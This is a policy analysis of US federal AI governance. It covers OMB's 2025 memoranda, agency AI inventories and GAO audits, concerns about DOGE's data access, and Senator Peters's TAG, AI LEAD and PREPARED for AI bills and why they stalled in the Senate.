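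The administration's fact sheet, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*, said that the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* argued that they continued existing policy. Brookings is closer to the truth about the offices, lists and procedures, but the White House has a better case on the policy's purpose, because the policy now treats slow adoption as the main problem. The loss of notice is also a real change for the public.

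M-25-22, which replaced M-24-18, covers how agencies buy AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), as the memorandum is titled, cites the Advancing American AI Act in its opening paragraph. According to the OECD (2026), the memorandum is meant to keep agencies from depending on one vendor, track how well AI performs, and involve officials from several fields in each purchase. It also favours American-made AI. The National Law Review noted that it leaves out ordinary commercial products with AI built in, so an agency can acquire a good deal of AI through routine software without following the memorandum.

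### What a new president cannot remove

The inventories have the firmest legal basis, since the Advancing American AI Act obliges OMB to require them until early 2028. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* cites Peters's act as a basis for the agency's list. The contract safeguards are also based on the act, and OMB cites the relevant section in M-25-21, where it promises new procurement guidance. The annual training is based on the AI Training Act, which OMB cites in a footnote to the same memo (copy released by the ACLU, 2025). Agencies' plans for complying with OMB's guidance are based on the AI in Government Act of 2020.

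The Chief AI Officers and the detailed precautions for high-impact AI are less secure because OMB chose to require them and can also weaken them. Neither of Peters's 2022 laws requires an agency to appoint such an officer, test a system before use or hear an appeal. Peters tried to put the officers into law through the AI LEAD Act and the precautions through the PREPARED for AI Act.

Agencies also have a lot of discretion over which systems count as high-impact. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for hiring decisions, including pre-employment screening. But in August 2026 the federal personnel office told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions are compatible if a person actually makes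 the decision. If that person usually accepts the AI's ranking, the AI has in effect decided, but the applicant loses the protections that apply to high-impact AI.

### Counting the government's AI

OMB published the combined inventory for 2025 on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 in 2024, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is a rise of 105 per cent. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports a rise of 69 per cent, and a 2025 total five times the number reported in 2023. The rates differ because there are two totals for 2024. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives the higher one, 2,133, which fits the smaller increase.

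Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the 3,611 uses in the inventory, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). FedScoop reported that they had retired roughly another 9 per cent. About two in five were still at an earlier stage, so the inventory includes planned uses, as the act requires.

A longer list can also mean that agencies have become better at reporting. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* describes its 2024 list as giving more information about more uses than the 2023 list, after OMB had issued detailed reporting instructions. The Small Business Administration (SBA), a clearer case, published no inventory from 2021 to 2024 and then listed seven uses for 2025, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. But it had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans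 since at least 2021 and had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. By March 2025, each of the 21 had been stopped, paused or never deployed.

Some of the growth is surely real. At 11 agencies that GAO examined, reported uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all reported AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110 (GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, 2025). Better record-keeping alone would hardly raise one type of AI ninefold while the total only doubled. But the totals don't measure scale, because a chatbot for a whole department and a tool for one small office can each count as one use. Brookings notes that agencies report on themselves, are sometimes unsure what to include, and do not always give each use an identifier that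 would let outsiders track it from year to year.

### What the auditors found

GAO's first broad review, in December 2023, found about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but also incomplete and inaccurate inventories. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. GAO reported in September 2025 that the agencies had carried out four of them by July and that 16 of the 19 had not completed any. OMB, which is supposed to supervise the other agencies, declined to meet GAO's staff for that report and did not respond to the draft.

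In March 2026 GAO reported on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose audit algorithm Peters had criticised in 2023. It found that more than a quarter of the AI uses in the agency's inventory had no stated benefit, and that the inventory omitted several AI tools that the IRS had contracted for to help build criminal cases. The act allows agencies to keep sensitive law enforcement information from the public, but GAO treated these as omissions that better internal processes could fix. Staff cuts had also left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop AI tools, according to a summary of the report by GAO (2026).

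GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. OMB wants agencies to share these lessons through an online repository run by GSA, but officials at GSA itself, the Department of Defense, DHS and the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they were not ready to do so. FedScoop reported that these agencies' own policies did not require them to collect the lessons. If one agency learns to write a good contract clause on data rights or testing, other agencies may therefore not benefit. Rayid Ghani had hoped that common contract templates would solve this problem.

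The SBA has missed several requirements. It published its first public AI inventory in March 2026, two months late and more than three years after Peters's act became law. In May, GAO found that the agency had not consistently reported its uses of AI. In September, its inspector general found that it still had no final AI strategy, had not convened its AI governance board and had no process for identifying high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). M-25-21 had required the board by July 2025 and the strategy by the end of September 2025.

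The inspector general also found that the inventory omitted a pilot that used AI to look for fraud in pandemic loans. SBA managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and M-25-21 lists the detection of fraud against government services among the uses presumed to be high-impact. Michigan's MiDAS system caused harm by wrongly flagging fraud. M-25-21 exempts small pilots from the precautions for high-impact uses only if the Chief AI Officer certifies them and the agency tracks the certification centrally. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress would give the SBA 45 days to explain how it will follow the inventory section of Peters's act, which it must already follow.

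### DOGE and the limits of oversight

The inventories depend on agency officials knowing what AI their agency uses. DOGE staff worked inside many agencies from early 2025, which raised the question of whether officials did know. In March 2025 Peters wrote to 24 agencies about DOGE's access to their systems and asked GAO for an audit, according to his *Peters Presses Agency Leaders on DOGE Access to Federal IT Systems*. He cited reports that DOGE planned to use AI on agency data.

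In his letter to DHS (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2025), Peters asked for a list of every AI tool and model that people affiliated with DOGE had used on the department's data, along with the contracts, the purposes, and any security and privacy assessments. Most of the letter was about other matters, such as who worked for DOGE, what clearances they held, which systems they had entered and what data they had copied or combined. He set a deadline of 11 April.

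Many of Peters's requests went unanswered, so his staff visited the Social Security Administration (SSA), GSA and the federal personnel office in May and June. Their minority staff report, which the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published in September 2025, draws on those visits, whistleblower disclosures, court filings and press reports. Republican committee staff joined at least the GSA and SSA visits, but the conclusions are those of Peters and the Democratic staff. Agencies refused to let Peters's staff interview DOGE's teams and did not answer their follow-up questions.

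The main finding came from whistleblowers, including Chuck Borges, the former SSA chief data officer whose case Peters had raised with Kratsios. They said that DOGE staff had access to personal data on all Americans, including Social Security numbers, in a cloud system without verified security controls, and that the agency could not see how they were using the data. The report also cites an internal SSA risk assessment, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, that estimated a 35 to 65 per cent likelihood of a breach with a "catastrophic adverse effect". Peters's press release, *Peters Report Finds that DOGE Continues to Operate Unchecked*, quoted only the upper end. The estimate does not show that a breach had occurred. Kullgren (2025), in *DOGE Social Security Handling Called Risky in Democrats' Report*, noted that the SSA did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

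Early in 2026 Peters asked the SSA for records and interviews, and its inspector general for a full investigation. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Calls for Independent Investigation into DOGE Activities at SSA* says a Justice Department court filing revealed that DOGE staff had used an unapproved outside server, moved SSA data out of the agency, and been in contact with a political group that wanted to compare the data with state voter rolls. The administration does not seem to have answered Peters publicly, but the SSA has acknowledged that DOGE staff may have broken agency policy and federal law, including by sharing data on up to 1,100 people without authorisation. This supports his warning about weak supervision, though it is much less than the exposure of every American's data feared in the report.

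Very little of this evidence is about AI. The report's five findings cover privacy and security, unclear authority, secrecy, and DOGE's exemption from ordinary agency rules. An insecure copy of the Social Security database would be just as dangerous if nobody ran an AI model on it. The main laws at issue are older statutes on privacy, records and information security. Peters asked separately about AI tools, and the agencies have not publicly answered. Brookings found that the inventories leave out DOGE's AI projects, so they do not answer his question either.

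## What further safeguards did he propose, and why did they stall?

In 2023 and 2024 Peters introduced four more AI bills, two of which would have added the testing and public notice missing from his 2022 laws. HSGAC approved all four while he was chair, but the full Senate never voted on any of them. They lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

| Bill | Republican partners | Committee vote | Last recorded action |
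|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Training Act | Mike Braun (Indiana) | Approved by early June 2023 | Committee report, 2 November 2023 |
| TAG Act | Braun, James Lankford (Oklahoma) | 10–1, 14 June 2023 | Senate calendar, 22 August 2023 |
| AI LEAD Act | John Cornyn (Texas) | 10–2, 26 July 2023 | Senate calendar, 10 September 2024 |
| PREPARED for AI Act | Thom Tillis (North Carolina) | 8–3, 31 July 2024 | Senate calendar, 16 December 2024 |

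### Managers and Chief AI Officers

The AI Leadership Training Act would have extended AI training from procurement staff to supervisors and managers. The federal personnel office would have had to provide and regularly update a course on AI's capabilities, risks and ethical implications. Managers could then judge whether a tool suited their agency's work, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Committee Passes Peters and Braun Bipartisan Legislation to Establish Artificial Intelligence Training*.

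The AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment (AI LEAD) Act would have put a Chief AI Officer in every agency. MeriTalk reported that each officer would also have had to write a strategy explaining how the agency planned to use AI and what safeguards it had. A council of these officers would have coordinated practice across government, and each agency would have had an AI governance board. The Act would have expired after five years. A House version followed in June 2024, according to GovInfo's *AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment (AI LEAD) Act*.

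In 2025, Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley wrote S. 2937, a different bill with the same short name. That bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, concerns companies' liability for harmful AI products.

### The TAG Act

The *Transparent Automated Governance (TAG) Act* addressed the complaint Peters had made at his first hearing, that people often do not know AI played a part in a decision about them. The Senate committee adopted an amended text that gave OMB 270 days to issue guidance and agencies another 270 days to follow it.

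The guidance would have covered "critical decisions", meaning those that meaningfully affect a person's access to things such as jobs, housing, health care, asylum or public benefits. If an automated system determined or substantially influenced such a decision, the agency would have had to tell the person so in plain language, no later than when it issued the decision. If the person dealt with the system directly, the agency would also have had to disclose that at the time. The bill probably would not have covered a chatbot that only answered general questions, because it would not contribute to a critical decision.

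In *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Require Transparency of Federal Government’s Use*, Peters's office promised an appeals process that would "ensure there is a human review", but the bill's text was weaker. It would have required agencies to set up appeals for people harmed "as a direct result" of an automated system, but it said only that agencies "should" offer review by an independent person "as appropriate". OMB could have exempted some systems altogether, and agencies could have skipped any step that required a formal regulation. The act would have expired after ten years.

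The bill also appealed to people who distrust government. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the same text in the House in December 2023 with one other Republican and two Democrats. "I don't trust the government, and I don't trust AI," he said, as quoted in Government Executive's *House lawmakers join push for agencies to disclose public-impacting AI uses* (2024).

### The PREPARED for AI Act

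Peters and Tillis introduced the PREPARED for AI Act on 11 June 2024. It was by far the broadest of the four and included the main parts of the AI LEAD Act: the Chief AI Officers, their council and the governance boards. It would have required agencies to sort their uses of AI by risk and take extra precautions with the riskiest.

The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* defined a use as high-risk if the AI's output was a principal basis for certain decisions. These included decisions that could substantially affect safety or that significantly affected a person's rights or access to credit, housing, work or important government services. Each agency would have had 180 days to set up a way of identifying high-risk uses and a year to classify the AI it already had. The bill did not cover independent regulatory agencies.

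Starting a year after enactment, the bill would have required agencies to include certain terms in any contract to buy AI for a high-risk use. The vendor would have had to disclose what it built the system for and what could go wrong, supply documents on training data and known limitations, and accept continued testing. It would also have had to follow NIST's risk framework, which is otherwise voluntary. The government would have kept its rights over its data, including protection against unauthorised use to improve the vendor's commercial products.

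After 18 months, agencies could not have started a high-risk use until they had tested the system in real working conditions, trained the staff who would rely on it, and set rules for human involvement and public notice. They would also have had to decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks. If an agency found that they did not, it "may decide to reevaluate" the use, but the text does not plainly forbid it to go ahead. The bill gave systems already in use only 270 days to comply with the same section, half the time it gave new ones.

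An agency head could have waived a precaution for up to a year if, for example, following it would have seriously impeded critical work. The agency would have had to send its reasons to Congress and OMB within 15 days and stop using the system if it still did not comply when the year ended.

Three uses would have had no waiver because the bill banned them outright:

- reading people's emotions from their faces in order to act on the result
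- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or politics and acting on it, with an exception for estimating age in child abuse investigations
- scoring people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour in ways that could lead to discrimination

The bill would also have required agencies to include more detail in their public inventories: each use's risk level, the reason for it, and the types of training data behind high-risk uses. Agencies could still have withheld sensitive uses, but they would have had to disclose how many and publish an unclassified summary of each.

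Two voluntary pilot programmes were meant to make it easier for agencies to buy AI. Under the first, which capped each contract at $25 million, an agency could have paid several companies for up to a year to prove an idea, then for up to another year to try it on a small scale, before committing the rest of the money. The second covered research and prototypes up to $10 million. The staged contracts resemble Devaki Raj's 2023 recommendation to Peters that agencies test products on the real task before choosing one.

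### How the two bills would treat a fraud detector

Suppose a federal agency wants to use software to score disability benefit claims for likely fraud and stop payment on those above a set score. The score would be a principal basis for denying someone a benefit, so the use would be high-risk under PREPARED.

Before buying, the agency would record the purpose, expected benefits and risks, and decide which further assessments it needed, such as one on civil rights. The vendor would describe the kinds of data it used to train the system, any bias it expected from that data, how it had measured performance and where the system was known to fail. The agency would then test the software on real claims. The test should show how often the software flagged honest people, which may not be clear from a vendor's overall accuracy figure. Staff would also learn when to overrule a score.

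Suppose the system wrongly flags a claimant and the agency stops her payments. Under TAG, the agency would have to tell her that an automated system had influenced the decision and let her appeal if the system had directly caused the harm. She might also get a review by a person who had no part in the original decision. But TAG left the contents of the notice to OMB, so she might not learn her score or the reason for it. PREPARED would not give her the vendor's documents, and neither bill would keep her payments going during the appeal.

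PREPARED classed the wrongful denial of a benefit because of an AI malfunction as an "adverse outcome". If the agency found the error first, it would have had to report it to the vendor and work with the vendor on a fix, unless the agency head waived this in writing. If the vendor found it first, the vendor would have had to tell the agency, explain the cause and hand over the data directly connected to the error. OMB's procedures would have had to ensure that other agencies heard about it. These reports could have protected later claimants even if the first one never appealed.

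The PREPARED and TAG bills would have covered different systems. If officials weighed an automated score alongside other evidence, the agency could argue that the score was not a principal basis for the decision and that PREPARED's precautions therefore did not apply. TAG would still have applied if the score substantially influenced the result. Neither bill would have covered Michigan's MiDAS system, probably, because a state agency ran it and both bills applied to federal agencies.

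### Objections and replies

Rand Paul, then the ranking member, told the committee that the AI LEAD Act seemed like a good idea "on the surface" but that agencies should not get new money for the Chief AI Officer posts. He proposed ending the law after two years instead of five, and the committee rejected his amendment. PREPARED later partly addressed his concern about cost by letting an agency give the title to an official it already employed, if that person had expertise in AI.

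He was the only senator to vote against TAG, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023) gives no reason for his vote. Cost is a poor explanation, because the document includes a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate that TAG would cost the government less than $500,000.

All seven Republicans on the committee opposed PREPARED. Paul, Lankford and Rick Scott voted against it, and the other four registered their opposition by proxy. All but Paul had supported TAG 13 months earlier, and Lankford had co-sponsored it. Tillis, PREPARED's Republican co-sponsor, did not sit on the committee.

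The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment (PREPARED)* (2024) does not explain the dissents. One reason may be that PREPARED would have put many more duties on agencies and vendors than TAG, which mostly told agencies to inform people. Politics may also have mattered. Two weeks before the vote, the Republican Party adopted a platform promising to repeal President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and PREPARED would have written into law much of what OMB required under that order.

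Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes precautionary regulation of AI. He argues that making developers prove a technology safe before release holds back many useful products to prevent harms that may never happen. He would rather rely on existing law and add narrow rules when real problems appear. His main target is regulation of private industry, so the argument fits PREPARED only in part. The bill would not have restricted what companies sold to buyers outside the federal government. But it would have made agencies wait for tests and paperwork, and small vendors might have found the documents expensive to produce. Jennifer Pahlka had warned Peters in January 2024 that each new procurement rule adds to the many that officials already struggle to apply.

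Supporters replied that AI had already caused harm. The committee cited an addiction-risk model that led to patients in severe pain being refused painkillers, a translation tool that contributed to the wrongful denial of an Afghan refugee's asylum claim, and a mortgage algorithm that turned down applicants of colour whose backgrounds were similar to those of white applicants. These cases support testing, but in the committee's account only the translation tool belonged to a federal body, so PREPARED would not have directly governed the other two.

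Alexandra Reeve Givens, who had told Peters about MiDAS in 2023, argued that the safeguards would help agencies make "smarter and more informed procurement decisions". Her comments appear in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters and Tillis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Ensure the Federal Government Safely*. The American branch of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers also backed the bill.

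Peters also made concessions before the vote. In his substitute text, he focused the bill more narrowly on high-risk uses, added protections for small businesses' ability to compete, and asked for a report on speeding up extremely low-risk uses. CBO estimated that the bill would cost $86 million over five years, with $77 million for the two purchasing pilots and $9 million for the new policies and reports. A senator worried about spending could therefore have asked to drop the pilots and keep the safeguards.

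### Why none of them passed

Opposition best explains why PREPARED failed. JD Supra (2024) described the committee vote as party-line and reported plans to win more Republican support. The *Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee Record* (2024) shows that the committee had put off the bill a week earlier, when Paul had at least six amendments pending. A bill this divisive would have needed time for debate on the Senate floor or a place in a larger package, but it reached the calendar only 18 days before the Congress ended.

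TAG had broad support and spent more than 16 months on the Senate calendar. Peters's spokesperson said it would not need floor time, because his office hoped to pass it by unanimous consent or in a larger package. Paul's vote against the bill in committee made unanimous consent unreliable, although there is no public sign that he formally blocked it. The annual defence laws passed in December 2023 and December 2024 did not include it.

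Some of the delay arose in Peters's own committee. After approving the AI LEAD Act, HSGAC took more than 13 months to send it to the calendar (Congress Docket, *AI LEAD Act*, 2023). By then the bill had lost much of its urgency, because in March 2024 OMB had ordered agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers.

Executive action also weakened the case for TAG. In 2023, CBO expected existing orders and memoranda to satisfy most of the bill's requirements. But the general notice requirement in OMB's March 2024 memorandum lasted only until April 2025, whereas TAG would have required notice by law for ten years.

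The bills had already failed before the majority changed in January 2025. The change made a second attempt harder because Paul now decided which bills the committee considered.

### Workers, Chinese AI and state laws

In April 2025 Peters introduced S. 1290, the Artificial Intelligence and Critical Technology Workforce Framework Act, with Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican. It revived a bill the two had introduced in 2024. The bill would have NIST describe the tasks, knowledge and skills that AI jobs involve, as it already does for cybersecurity, so that employers and colleges could use the same terms. It would not regulate AI systems. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, where Paul has no say over the agenda.

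Two months later Peters and Rick Scott introduced the Senate version of the No Adversarial AI Act. It would have the government keep a list of AI from companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and bar agencies from using it, with exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Scott had voted against PREPARED, so he evidently preferred a ban based on where AI comes from to rules based on what it does. The ban would address Peters's old worry about depending on an adversary's technology, but it would not help a claimant whom an American system wrongly accused of fraud.

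Peters has also backed rules for private companies. In September 2023 he was one of 11 Democratic co-sponsors of Senator Ron Wyden's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to require companies to assess the effects of automated systems used in important decisions.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from President Trump's budget bill that tied federal broadband money to a ten-year pause on enforcing state AI laws. Peters voted to remove it, and Tillis, his partner on PREPARED, cast the only vote against removal. Peters's vote is consistent with his later questioning of Michael Kratsios. But because nearly every senator voted the same way, it is weak evidence of whether he would accept a federal law that replaced state rules with strong national ones, as he had been willing to do for self-driving cars.
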